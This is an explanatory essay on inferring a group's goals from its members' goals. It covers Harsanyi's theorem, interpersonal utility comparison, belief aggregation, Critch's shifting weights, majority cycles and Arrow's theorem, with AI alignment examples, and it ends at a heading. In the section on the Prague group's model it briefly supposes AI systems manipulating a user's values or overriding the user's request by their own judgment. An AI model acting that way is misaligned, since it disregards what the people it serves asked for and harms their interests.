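# Inferring a group's goals from the goals of its members

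## What it means to infer a group's goal from its members' goals

Inferring a group's goals from its members' goals means working out what the group as a whole wants from what each member wants. The group may be a household, a committee, a company or a state, and some of its members may be AI systems. Economists study how to combine preferences in social choice theory. Philosophers who study collective intentionality ask whether a group can want or intend anything at all. Researchers in AI alignment (the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend) face the problem because one system may serve many people, and because a person or a machine may have parts with conflicting goals.

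People disagree about whether a group's goals can be inferred from its members' goals. Some hold that the group's goal is a weighted sum of the members' goals. Others say that no group goal follows until someone chooses a rule for combining them. Some philosophers hold that groups can have goals that may not match any member's, and some alignment researchers think that explaining agents made of other agents requires a theory that doesn't exist yet. Some of this disagreement is real, but some comes from conflating questions that have different answers.

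### Three questions about one group

For example, suppose a group of three has to choose among options X, Y and Z. Two members, Ana and Ben, are people. The third is an AI assistant that learned its preferences from Ana's feedback. The numbers measure how much each member favours each option.

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| AI assistant | 8 | 5 | 0 |

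Suppose an observer sees the group settle on Y and asks what the group actually pursues. This is a descriptive question, and evidence can help answer it. The three may want a compromise. Ben may be able to veto X and Ana to veto Z, which leaves only Y. Or Y may be where the group ends up when a meeting runs out of time.

Somebody who has to act for the group, such as a trustee or the designer of a system that serves all three, needs to know what to pursue on its behalf. Watching the group is not enough to find out, since it may have arrived at Y through bad habits or Ben's temper. Much work on alignment starts by assuming an answer. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) sets out four theses, at least two of which underlie most approaches in the field. One of the four is that an AI system serving several people should maximise the satisfaction of their aggregate preferences, which assumes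 that such preferences exist.

One can also reason backwards, from a group's goal to the goals of its members, but this inference is unreliable. The group in the table pursues Y even though none of its members ranks Y first. Three people who all strongly prefer Y could have made the same decision, so one cannot tell from the decision alone which of the two groups made it.

Philosophers of science call this underdetermination. The evidence fits several hypotheses equally well, so choosing among them requires something more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination* (2009) gives the example of someone who spent $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. The total rules out six oranges, but it fits one orange and eight apples as well as two oranges and six apples. A group's decision similarly rules out some combinations of members' goals but is consistent with many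 others.

### What the numbers mean

Each row of the table is a utility function, a set of numbers that represents an agent's preferences over outcomes and over gambles on outcomes. The numbers get their meaning from the gambles. Ana's utilities of 10 for X, 6 for Y and 0 for Z mean that she is indifferent between getting Y for certain and a gamble with a 60% chance of X and a 40% chance of Z. Ben is indifferent between Y and an even chance of X or Z, and the assistant is indifferent when the chance of X is 62.5%. Ana and the assistant therefore rank the options in the same order but can choose differently between gambles. If each could trade a certain Y for a 61% chance of X and a 39% chance of Z, Ana would take the gamble, because its expected utility for her is 6.1 and Y's is 6. The assistant would keep Y, because its utility is 5 and the gamble's is 4.88.

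The zero point and unit of a utility scale are arbitrary. Arbital's *Utility function* explains that multiplying all of an agent's utilities by 2 or by 12, or adding 5 to each, doesn't change the agent's choices. The multiplier has to be positive, because a negative one would reverse the preferences. Only the relative sizes of the differences between utilities are meaningful. Ben's 0, 5 and 10 could just as well be 7, 57 and 107, so the table doesn't show that Z is twice as good for him as Y. Such ratios would be meaningful only if rational preferences had to include a privileged zero, a further assumption that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* spells out.

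This hardly matters for one person choosing alone, but it matters a great deal for a group, because the rows have no common scale. Ana's 10 and Ben's 10 are the same number, but nothing in either utility function makes them equal amounts of anything. The claim that Ana gains more from X than Ben loses from it is an interpersonal comparison, and it needs a basis outside the two utility functions.

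An aggregation rule is a procedure that turns the members' goals, preferences or judgements into one for the group. Examples include adding up the members' scores for each option, taking a majority vote and letting one member decide. Some groups have written their rule into a constitution, while others follow only the custom of their meetings.

Machine learning uses something similar to a utility function, called a reward function, which assigns numbers to situations and actions to represent what an agent wants. Engineers usually write it by hand, using whatever feedback the environment offers. Bukharin, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Hierarchical Preference Design* that this often goes badly because the feedback signals have different scales and depend on one another in complicated ways. So even the designer of a single agent can face a problem like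 comparing Ana's 10 with Ben's 10.

### Two gaps

An observer sees Ana arguing for X or Ben walking out, not a table like the one above, so the first inference is from a member's behaviour to that member's goal. One way to make it is inverse reinforcement learning, which starts with observed behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and looks for behaviour that earns a high reward. Usually more than one reward function would explain the behaviour, so the method needs assumptions about how the agent's choices relate to what it wants.

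*Multi-agent predictive minds and AI alignment* gives the hypothetical example of five people in close contact, one of whom is motivated largely by what she thinks the other four want. An observer who studies her alone may then infer her goals less accurately than one who studies all five. If this is right, members' goals depend partly on the group itself. The essay recommends work on "inverse game theory", which would infer the objectives of several agents from how they interact.

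The other gap lies between the members' goals and the group's. Even if the observer had the whole table with exact values, it would contain no entry for the group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* distinguishes a choice that the evidence so far leaves open from one that all possible evidence would leave open. More observation may well narrow down what Ana wants, but observing Ana, Ben and the assistant individually will not show how to combine their goals unless some general principle fixes the method. The view that the group's goal is a weighted sum depends on such a principle, and its critics doubt either the principle or the weights.

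Facts about the group itself can help. If the three members have agreed to decide by majority vote, an observer can find that out and then infer the group's goal much more easily. The agreement doesn't settle whether they should decide that way.

### How the question arose in AI alignment

In a conversation at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, the alignment researcher Dylan Hadfield-Menell described a simplified corporation to Stuart Armstrong, a fellow alignment researcher. Its employees do not always act in its interest, so it will not behave like a rational maximiser of shareholder value. Hadfield-Menell asked whether one could still deduce, from the company's behaviour and internal structure, that shareholder value is its true goal.

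Armstrong worked on the problem using an imaginary robot that has to move an object, A, into storage, but another object, B, is in the way. The top level of the robot's program commands it to grip A, a lower level determines that B has to be moved first, and a level below that controls the gripping of B. Just before gripping B, the robot turns on the radio. To an outside observer, this could be a mistake made while storing A, or a sign that music is also one of the system's goals.

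Armstrong wrote two versions of the lowest level of code, either of which would explain why the robot turns on the radio. In the first, the goal is to have B in the gripper, and the list of available plans wrongly includes turning on the radio as a way to achieve this. The robot tries the radio, B stays where it is, and the robot then grips B in the normal way. The second version has a longer goal, which includes a variable called "enjoyment", and turning on the radio is the plan for that part. Armstrong concludes that the first system's goal is to store A and that it makes one mistake. In the second, the low-level part has become a subagent with its own preference, and he considers the goal of the whole system underspecified, since storing A, playing the radio and various mixtures of the two all fit. Further structure could favour one of these interpretations. If another module reviews the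 code and keeps recommending the deletion of "enjoyment", that is evidence that the goal is storage alone. A company's legal and personnel departments may instead be evidence for including subagents' preferences in the overall goal, since part of their work is to keep conditions tolerable for employees even where shareholders gain nothing.

Hadfield-Menell, however, had wanted the case without subagents, in which the parts are merely inefficient. For this case, Armstrong infers a subroutine's job from the code that calls it. Suppose that a subroutine for suggesting plans returns a single plan, which is to turn on the radio and then grip B. The code that calls it runs the suggestions until B is in the gripper and checks each against that goal, so the subroutine's job is evidently to find ways of gripping B. Whether it does this job badly depends on the higher levels of the code. If a higher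 level counts the steps and penalizes them, turning on the radio is wasteful. If a higher level has a goal of getting the radio on, the plan is a good one, even though that goal never appears in the code near the subroutine. One can estimate the goal of the whole system by going through all the parts in this way, though Armstrong does not promise that this always works. The method requires labels such as "goal" to be reliably connected to the things they name, and even then several goals may fit.

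This is a sensible method for an organisation with a chain of command. A purchasing department has a job because other departments send it orders, and performance reviews resemble the routines that assess lower levels of code. The method helps much less with Ana, Ben and the assistant, because there is no higher level that calls on the three of them and from which we could infer their purpose. The method also doesn't settle what anyone should pursue on a group's behalf. Armstrong gives the example of a slave state that invades its neighbours. Its goal may be clear at every level, but an outsider can still give weight to the people inside it whom the state disregards.

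In 2022, the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group at Charles University in Prague proposed a model without the chain of command. It represents the "principal", the person or body with whom an AI system is to be aligned, as a system H with parts p<sub>1</sub> to p<sub>n</sub>, which have different wants (different utility functions, for instance). The parts share one model of the world, and an aggregation mechanism Σ, such as voting, turns their wants into what H does. H can be a committee or a single person with mixed motives. The table of Ana, Ben and the assistant is a case of this model with Σ left unspecified. The shared model of the world is a large simplification, because it rules out disagreement about facts, leaving only disagreement about what to want.

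Even with Σ filled in, "what H wants" remains ambiguous. *The self-unalignment problem*, which restated the model in 2023, offers several readings. The phrase may mean the output of Σ, or what the parts want separately. An AI system that served only the output might respond to a request for help with productivity by making the user care less about friends and art. One that served the parts, as it understood them, might respond to a request for a nice holiday for two by booking somewhere dreadful, because it had worked out that the user would on reflection prefer to break up. Another reading replaces Σ with a procedure that is Pareto-optimal, meaning it never settles on an option when another would be better for some part and worse for none. In the running example this excludes nothing, because every move from one option to another leaves either Ana or Ben worse off.

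The Prague group also objects to assuming that influence runs only from members to the whole. A movement can change its followers' goals, for example by turning them into cultists. This is one reason the Prague group wants a new theory of composite agents, which are systems made of agents that are themselves usefully described as having beliefs and goals.

### When a group counts as an agent

The usual account of "usefully described" in that definition is the intentional stance, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett set out in *True Believers* (1981). Taking this stance means deciding to treat something as a rational agent. One works out which beliefs and desires it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose, and predicts that it will act to further those desires in the light of those beliefs. Other ways to predict behaviour include the physical stance, which uses the laws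 of physics, and the design stance, which assumes that a thing will do what its makers designed it to do. Most people use the design stance to predict when an alarm clock will ring. Dennett claims that if the intentional stance reliably predicts much of a system's behaviour, then the system really does have beliefs and desires, and nothing more is needed for it to have them.

An obvious worry is that this would count everything as having beliefs and desires. Dennett's example is a lectern. If we credit it with believing that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wanting to stay there, it behaves exactly as predicted. He replies that the intentional stance adds no predictive power here, because we already knew the lectern would stay put and made up the beliefs and desires to fit.

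Another worry, which Dennett takes from Robert Nozick, is that agency would then depend on how clever the observer is. Martians with perfect knowledge of physics could predict every movement on Wall Street without mentioning beliefs. Dennett answers that they would miss a real pattern. A broker who orders 500 shares of General Motors could have moved his fingers or pitched his voice in countless other ways with the same effect on the market, and only somebody who sees an order for shares can see what those ways have in common.

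Dennett's *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988) says that a system that passes the test is an intentional system "whatever its innards", so a group could pass without having a brain. *Interpreting Organizations* argues that organisations have a rational point of view from which they deliberate, that this makes them interpretable, and that they are genuine agents because they are interpretable. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* is more cautious. Attributing intentions to groups helps to predict and explain what they do, but false theories sometimes explain well too, so this success is only prima facie evidence that the attributions are true.

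Because the test ignores a group's inner workings, a group can pass it while its members' goals remain unknown. The goal that the test yields comes from the group's conduct, so passing does not show whether one could have inferred that goal from the members' goals.

The test does not guarantee a single answer. Dennett accepts that two rival interpretations of the same system may be about equally good, and that in some cases there is no fact of the matter about which is right. He considers this negligible in practice for human beings, because they are so complicated and have so many connections with their surroundings. A simple thermostat, by contrast, fits many interpretations. The same mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train if it were attached to different equipment, so there is little reason to say that its states are about warmth. Fewer and fewer interpretations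 would fit as it gained eyes and ears, some knowledge of geography and the task of buying its own fuel.

Groups presumably fall at many points on that scale. A large company with researchers, accountants and lawyers responds to its surroundings in so many ways that most accounts of its goals will fail to fit some of them. A group of three that has picked Y once is closer to the lectern. "They want a compromise" and "they want to keep Ben quiet" both fit that choice, and neither has yet been used to predict anything. To tell them apart, an observer would need to see the group choose from new options, where the best compromise and the option that keeps Ben quiet are different.

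## The view that the group's goal is a weighted sum of the members' goals

The best-known argument for this view is a theorem from the economist John Harsanyi's *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). Harsanyi proved that if a group is rational about risk and never goes against a unanimous preference of its members, its utility function is a weighted sum of theirs. His premises do not mention addition. Utilitarians had long wanted to add up people's welfare, but Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, finds no argument in either Bentham or Mill for adding welfare rather than combining it in some other way.

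### Harsanyi's theorem

The theorem applies to members whose preferences over gambles satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, list four. Completeness requires a member to prefer one of any two gambles or find them equally good. Transitivity requires a member who prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C. Independence requires that if Ana prefers one gamble to another, mixing the same chance of a third gamble into both does not reverse her preference. Continuity applies when she ranks X above Y and Y above Z. She must then prefer a gamble between X and Z to getting Y for certain if the chance of X is high enough, and prefer getting Y for certain if the chance of X is low enough. A member who satisfies all four axioms has a utility function like those in the table's rows for Ana, Ben and the AI assistant.

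The group's own preferences have to satisfy the same axioms. They also have to satisfy the Pareto condition. If every member finds one gamble at least as good as another, so must the group, and if some member also strictly prefers it, the group must too. Finally, the members and the group must all use the same probabilities, which *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) identifies as an implicit assumption of the theorem. A group that meets these conditions ranks its options by

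W = w<sub>1</sub>U<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub>U<sub>2</sub> + … + w<sub>n</sub>U<sub>n</sub>

where U<sub>1</sub> to U<sub>n</sub> are the members' utilities and w<sub>1</sub> to w<sub>n</sub> are positive weights. The weights stay the same whatever situation the group is in.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk show where the addition comes from with an example about fruit, which works equally well for Ana and Ben. Suppose both like bananas most (utility 1) and coconuts least (utility 0). Ana would also enjoy an apple and Ben a strawberry. On the group's scale, coconuts for both have utility 0 and bananas for both have utility 1. Now compare two ways of using a coin:

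- Heads gives Ana an apple and Ben a strawberry, and tails gives them both coconuts.
- Heads gives Ana an apple and Ben a coconut, and tails gives Ana a coconut and Ben a strawberry.

Ana has an even chance of an apple or a coconut either way, and Ben has an even chance of a strawberry or a coconut. Both are indifferent, so by the Pareto condition the group is indifferent too, and its expected utilities must be equal:

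½W(apple, strawberry) + ½ × 0 = ½W(apple, coconut) + ½W(coconut, strawberry)

Doubling both sides shows that the group's utility for giving both of them the fruit they like is the sum of its utilities for giving it to each alone. We can find the weights by looking at one person at a time. If Ben gets a coconut regardless, only Ana's outcome varies, so the group has to follow her preferences. The group's utility for giving her an apple is therefore her own utility for an apple multiplied by a fixed number, her weight, which is the group's utility for giving her a banana and Ben a coconut. Ben's weight comes from the same reasoning.

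The coin example also shows what an egalitarian might dislike about the premises. The first use of the coin always treats Ana and Ben alike, while the second always leaves one of them with a coconut and the other with something better. Greaves notes that anyone who thinks equality of well-being matters in itself has a reason to reject a Pareto condition that applies to gambles. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk also mention an objection to independence that the economist Peter Diamond raised in 1967. If the group has one banana and one coconut to hand out and does not mind who gets which, independence implies that tossing a coin is just as good as giving Ana the banana, but many people would say that tossing the coin is fairer.

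### What the theorem leaves open

The fruit proof assumes that any outcome for Ana can be combined with any outcome for Ben. According to Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, Harsanyi's own proof also relied on this assumption, though he did not say so explicitly until 1992. The assumption fails for X, Y and Z, because whichever one the group chooses applies to everybody. Other proofs don't need the assumption, but without it more than one set of weights may fit the same group.

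For the group in the table, the theorem excludes very little. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) observes that when members' preferences are diverse enough, any preferences that satisfy the axioms are some linear combination of the members' preferences. The three rows of the table are diverse enough, so the theorem would exclude nothing here if weights could be negative. Harsanyi acknowledged in his 1955 paper that ruling out negative weights takes an additional postulate.

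The full Pareto condition makes the weights positive, which does rule out some group rankings. Ana and the assistant prefer Y to an even chance of X or Z, and Ben is indifferent, so the group must prefer Y to that gamble. It therefore cannot rank Y last. Four of the six possible rankings remain, and each option comes first in at least one of them.

The weights determine which option comes first. Multiplying Ben's utilities by a positive number k doesn't change his preferences, but it makes the sums 18 for X, 11 + 5k for Y and 10k for Z.

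| k | X | Y | Z | Highest sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 16 | 10 | X |
| 2 | 18 | 21 | 20 | Y |
| 3 | 18 | 26 | 30 | Z |

X wins if k is below 1.4, Y wins between 1.4 and 2.2, and Z wins above 2.2. Doubling Ben's utilities has the same effect as doubling his weight. As *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness* (2019) points out, one can always absorb the weights into the utility functions and write the result as an unweighted sum. "Everyone has equal weight" therefore means nothing until the utilities have a common unit. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) makes this point about applied welfare economics, where it is standard to average utilities across the population. Harsanyi's theorem allows averaging but does not show that the weights should be equal.

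Even complete knowledge of the group's preferences would not always reveal the weights. Weights of 1 for each member give sums of 18, 16 and 10. Weights of 1.5 for Ana, 1.1 for Ben and 0.5 for the assistant give 19, 17 and 11. Each sum in the second set is 1 higher than in the first, so both sets represent the same preferences. Somebody could therefore predict every choice this group would make between gambles on X, Y and Z without knowing whether the assistant counts as much as Ana or a third as much.

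### Ways of fixing the weights

One simple proposal is to rescale each member's utilities so that their worst option is 0 and their best is 1, then add them up. Economists call this rule relative utilitarianism. Ana's utilities become 1, 0.6 and 0, Ben's become 0, 0.5 and 1, and the assistant's become 1, 0.625 and 0. The sums are 2 for X, 1.725 for Y and 1 for Z, so the group should choose X.

However, the result of this rescaling depends on which other options are on the list. Suppose somebody suggests a fourth option, V, which is very bad for Ana (−30) and the assistant (−24) and as bad as X for Ben (0). Adding V widens the ranges of Ana's and the assistant's utilities, so rescaling shrinks the differences between their other options. Ana's utilities for X, Y and Z are now 1, 0.9 and 0.75, and the assistant's are 1, about 0.91 and 0.75. Ben's don't change. The sums are now 2 for X, about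 2.31 for Y and 2.5 for Z, so the group should switch from X to Z because of an option it was never going to choose. The group could avoid this by fixing a list of all possible options in advance, but then somebody would have to decide what goes on it.

Equal ranges may also be undesirable. If X would save Ana's job and Z would only save Ben a short walk, giving Ana and Ben each a range of 1 treats the walk as equal in importance to the job.

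Another proposal is to divide each member's utilities by their standard deviation, so that every member's utilities have the same variance. This takes all the options into account, whereas the range depends only on the best and the worst. With the original three options it again selects X, and adding V again switches the result to Z. It also requires deciding how to count options. Listing two nearly identical versions of Y as separate options changes everybody's variance, although the group has gained no real choice. Giving the options probabilities instead of counting them would solve this only if there were some reason to choose one set of probabilities over another.

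Harsanyi himself imagined an impartial observer who has an equal chance of being any member of the group, with that member's tastes as well as circumstances. A rational observer would choose the option with the highest expected utility, which is the one with the highest average utility across members because the chances are equal. *Harsanyi’s simple “proof” of utilitarianism* quotes his claim in the 1955 paper that this gives the average "without any additional ethical postulates".

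However, equal chances don't provide a common unit. To evaluate X, the observer has to consider being Ana with X and being Ben with X, and Ana's and Ben's preferences don't settle how a gain for one compares with a loss for the other. Even among observers who give everyone the same chance, one who thinks Ben has twice as much at stake will use k = 2 and choose Y, while one who thinks he has three times as much will choose Z.

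Harsanyi thought that people could make such comparisons. In *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (2008) he gives the example of having a spare ticket to a Mozart concert and deciding which friend would enjoy it most. This means comparing utility differences, or how much better off each friend would be with the ticket. The sum requires only this kind of comparison, so it doesn't matter which friend is already better off. He suggests that people's utility functions differ because of their genes, education and experiences, and that the psychological laws connecting these to utility are the same for everyone. If we knew those laws, we could compare Ana with Ben. We know very little about them, so he expects significant errors, especially about people from very different backgrounds, and thinks that some comparisons may be impossible. For example, he imagines people who claim to greatly enjoy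 a kind of esoteric abstract art that he doesn't enjoy, and sees no way to tell whether they really enjoy it or are deceiving themselves.

This seems right about the Mozart ticket, and it means that the weights are not simply arbitrary. But they come from judgements about psychology that don't follow from the members' preferences. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk reach equal weights in a similar way, but they make the comparison between people an explicit premise. If it makes sense to say that Ana and Ben are equally well off, one can add a principle of impartiality that says swapping their levels of well-being makes the outcome neither better nor worse. It follows that everybody's utility depends on well-being in the same way, apart from a constant that doesn't affect the choice.

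### Whether a sum of utilities is a sum of welfare

The economist Amartya Sen argued that even if we had settled the weights, Harsanyi would not have justified utilitarianism. John Weymark developed the objection in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism* (1991). Utilitarians want to add up well-being, but the numbers in the theorem describe preferences over gambles, and nothing in the theorem shows that they also measure well-being.

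Gustafsson and Kowalczyk illustrate the objection with two outcomes. In the first, two people each have 5 units of well-being. In the second, one person has 10 and the other has none. A utilitarian finds the outcomes equally good because the total well-being is the same. Now suppose that each person's utility is the square root of their well-being, which makes them cautious about gambling with it. The utilities then add up to about 4.47 in the first outcome and 3.16 in the second. A group that ranks outcomes by this sum satisfies all of Harsanyi's premises, but it gives extra importance to people who are badly off, a view called prioritarianism.

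Harsanyi did not accept that this was a real difference. In a reply that Greaves quotes, he called Sen's proposal a "rather elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation", because Sen would use people's utilities to evaluate policies while refusing to call them welfare. Greaves concedes that Harsanyi failed to grasp Sen's point but argues that he was right not to. She thinks words like "well-being" did not refer to any precise quantity before decision theory. People could say that one outcome was better for somebody than another, but it was indeterminate whether the difference was twice as large as some other difference. Harsanyi proposed one way to make this precise and then showed that utilitarianism, understood this way, follows from his premises.

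She compares this to boxes in a warehouse. We may be able to tell which of two boxes is bigger by seeing which fits through the door. But "twice as big" could mean twice the volume or twice the length of each side, and we have to choose. On this view, Sen has no independent measure of well-being that the utilities could fail to match.

But Gustafsson and Kowalczyk list several other ways to choose, including asking how many years in one condition would be as good for someone as one year in another. A more direct reply to Sen assumes that one gamble is better for a person than another exactly when it has higher expected well-being (Bernoulli's hypothesis). Utility is then well-being on a different scale, and the theorem does give utilitarianism. But the hypothesis also implies that risking all their well-being on an even chance of doubling it is just as good for someone as keeping what they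 have, which is hard to believe. In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* (2005), Weymark accepts that a reply by Broome and Risse identifies a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, but he does not think that the reply succeeds.

How much this objection matters depends on why one wants to know the group's goal. For predicting or representing what people prefer, preferences over gambles are the right input, so the objection doesn't matter. A trustee who wants Ana, Ben and the others to be well off has more reason to worry, because Ana's 6 for Y might mean that Y is nearly as good for her as X, or that Y is not very good for her and she just dislikes taking risks.

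### Members who disagree about the facts

So far everybody has used the same probabilities. Suppose instead that Ana and Ben disagree about the chance of rain tomorrow. Ana thinks it is 80% and Ben thinks it is 40%. They can wait until tomorrow to choose, the assistant is not involved, and the weather doesn't affect how much either of them likes X, Y or Z.

They could agree on Y now, or agree to choose X if it rains and Z if it doesn't, which amounts to a bet. Ana expects a utility of 0.8 × 10 = 8 from the bet, compared with 6 from Y. Ben expects 0.6 × 10 = 6, compared with 5 from Y. So they both prefer the bet.

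Suppose the group adds the members' utilities with equal weights and has its own estimate of the chance of rain. The sum is 10 for X, 11 for Y and 10 for Z. The bet always leads to X or Z, so it is worth 10 whatever the chance of rain. The group therefore prefers Y, which violates the Pareto condition because every member prefers the bet.

Changing the weights doesn't fix the problem. Some weights would make the group accept this bet, but it would then get other bets wrong. To respect every unanimous preference, the group would have to weigh Ana's utilities against Ben's in proportion to 0.8 and 0.4 if it rains, and 0.2 and 0.6 if it stays dry. No single utility function can do both, so the group would have to give either Ana or Ben no weight at all. Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser published an impossibility theorem of this kind in 1979, for rules that combine beliefs and values separately,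 and Philippe Mongin proved further versions in 1995.

One response is that the group should not respect this sort of unanimity. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, calls it spurious because the members agree on what to do but disagree on why. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, likewise argue that society need not endorse a unanimous choice that rests on contradictory beliefs, and they apply the Pareto condition only to choices that involve identical beliefs. The group's utility function is then a weighted sum of the members' utility functions, and its probabilities are a weighted average of theirs, which statisticians call linear pooling. With equal weights for both, Ana and Ben's group would put the chance of rain at 60% and choose Y.

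*No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2013) defends a similar restriction by comparing bets with ordinary trade. If Ana swaps her apple for Ben's strawberry because their tastes differ, both can gain, since tastes can't be wrong. If they trade because their beliefs conflict, at least one of them may be mistaken. The paper therefore counts a unanimous preference only if some shared belief would make the choice attractive to everyone. The bet on rain fails this test because Ana would want it only if the chance of rain were above 60%, and Ben only if it were below 50%.

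This restriction is attractive, but averaging people's probabilities can ignore what they know. For example, Ana may have seen a weather forecast that Ben noticed was out of date. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) objects that the condition of Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler can force a group to do something that all its members would reject if they had properly pooled their private information. *Utilitarian Aggregation with Heterogeneous Beliefs* proposes another condition, which counts unanimity only under beliefs that society can consider reasonable. This still leads to separate sums for beliefs and tastes, but somebody must decide which beliefs are reasonable.

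### Weights that shift with the evidence

The other response keeps the full Pareto condition and gives up fixed weights. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, considers two people or countries that want to build a machine to act for both of them. They have different utility functions and beliefs, and each knows the other's beliefs. Before the machine starts, they negotiate its policy, which determines what it will do after any series of observations. They want a policy that is Pareto-optimal when each party judges its prospects by its own beliefs.

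Critch proves that a policy is Pareto-optimal exactly when it works as follows. Each player starts with some weight. After each observation, the machine multiplies each player's weight by the probability that the player had assigned to that observation. It then chooses the action with the highest weighted sum of expected utilities, calculating each player's expected utility from that player's own beliefs. If Ana and Ben have the same beliefs, both weights always change by the same factor, so their ratio stays constant and the result is Harsanyi's sum.

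Ana and Ben's bet on the weather is an example of this. Suppose they start with equal weights. If it rains, Ana's weight becomes proportional to 0.8 and Ben's to 0.4, so her weight is twice his. If it stays dry, the proportions are 0.2 and 0.6, so his weight is three times hers.

| | Ana's share of the weight | Ben's share | Weighted sum for X | For Y | For Z | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
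| Before observing | 1/2 | 1/2 | 5 | 5.5 | 5 | Y |
| After rain | 2/3 | 1/3 | 6.67 | 5.67 | 3.33 | X |
| After a dry day | 1/4 | 3/4 | 2.5 | 5.25 | 7.5 | Z |

A machine that had to choose immediately would choose Y, but one that could wait a day would carry out the bet that both of them wanted.

In Critch's example, Alice and Bob each get a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to their robot's sensors, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. If the robot gives Alice the whole cake when it looks red and Bob the whole cake when it looks green, each expects a utility of 27, compared with 20 from sharing it. A robot with fixed weights cannot follow this policy, because it always shares the cake if the weights are close to equal, and always gives the whole cake to one person if that person's weight is more than twice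 the other's. Critch also checks the borderline cases where the robot is indifferent between two actions, and shows that every policy with fixed weights is worse than the color-based policy for at least one of the two people.

The shift can become very large. Suppose the machine serves Ana and Ben for ten days, and each of them treats the days as independent and never changes their own estimate of the chance of rain. Each rainy day doubles Ana's weight relative to Ben's, and each dry day divides it by three. If it rains on eight of the days, she ends with about 28 times his weight, leaving him just over 3% of the total. Ben loses nearly all his influence over the machine's goal because he was bad at predicting rain, which has no bearing on how much consideration his goals deserve. Critch accepts that this looks counterintuitive, but argues that Ben would have agreed to the policy at the start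 because, by his own estimate, he expected to benefit from it. This will not convince anyone who thinks that unanimity based on contradictory beliefs is spurious.

The result also makes it harder to infer goals from behaviour. The machine follows a policy that Ana and Ben both chose, and their goals stay the same. But somebody watching it choose X after rain and Z after a dry day might conclude that their goals keep changing, or that they are fighting for control of it.

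Critch leaves open the question of whose goals the machine should serve. A policy that serves only one player is also Pareto-optimal, so the starting weights have to come from negotiation or somewhere else. Players might also misreport their beliefs and utilities to get a better deal. And if Ben has made observations that Ana hasn't, she should learn from him before betting against him. Critch suggests that she might give up some of her weight in exchange for what he knows.

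## The view that members' preferences fix no group goal until a rule is chosen

Harsanyi's theorem leaves the weights open, and Critch's machine must be given its starting weights. On a more sceptical view, the aggregation rule is missing too, and the members' preferences do not determine a group goal until somebody chooses one. Different rules give different goals. Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, applies this to machines that are supposed to act on society's values. He argues that society has no single aggregate ethical view, because the result depends on how one combines the individual views. The strongest support for this comes from social choice theory.

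### Majority cycles

Majority voting can fail as a way to combine preferences, even with only three people and three options. Suppose Carla, Dev and Eve rank A, B and C as follows.

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | A | B | C |
| Dev | B | C | A |
| Eve | C | A | B |

Carla and Eve prefer A to B, Carla and Dev prefer B to C, and Dev and Eve prefer C to A. Each person's ranking is consistent, but if the group's preferences follow the majority, the group prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, so it has no best option. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785.

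The group could still decide by voting on two options and then putting the winner against the third, but the order of the votes would determine the outcome. If A meets B first, A wins and then loses to C. Starting with B against C leads to A, and starting with A against C leads to B. Somebody who sees this group settle on C therefore learns mostly how the votes were ordered.

Ana, Ben and the AI assistant do not have this problem. X beats both Y and Z by two votes to one, and Y beats Z by the same margin, so majority voting gives the ranking X, Y, Z. The difficulty is finding a rule that works for both groups.

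### Arrow's theorem

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule can do everything one might reasonably ask of it. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, set out his conditions for a rule that turns the members' rankings into a group ranking:

- The rule works for any rankings the members might have.
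- The group's ranking is complete and transitive, like a rational member's.
- If every member prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how the members rank those two. Ana's opinion of Z, for example, cannot affect whether the group prefers X to Y.
- No member is a dictator, whose preferences always become the group's whatever the others want.

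The fourth condition, independence of irrelevant alternatives, differs from the independence axiom for gambles in Harsanyi's theorem. Arrow proved that no rule meets all five conditions when there are at least three options.

A group of three, with a rule that treats all members alike and all options alike, shows why. Given independence, the group's ranking of each pair can depend only on how many members prefer each option. When two members disagree with the third, the rule can follow the majority, follow the minority, or declare a tie. Following the majority produces the cycle above, and following the minority produces the same cycle in reverse, so the rule must declare a tie. Suppose that Carla ranks the options A, B, C, Dev ranks them B, A, C, and Eve ranks them A, C, B. A and B tie, because only Dev prefers B. B and C also tie, because only Eve prefers C. By transitivity A and C must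 tie too, but all three people prefer A to C. So every rule of this kind breaks one of the conditions. Arrow's proof also covers rules that favour some members or some options, and it shows that only dictatorships meet all the conditions.

### What each escape gives up

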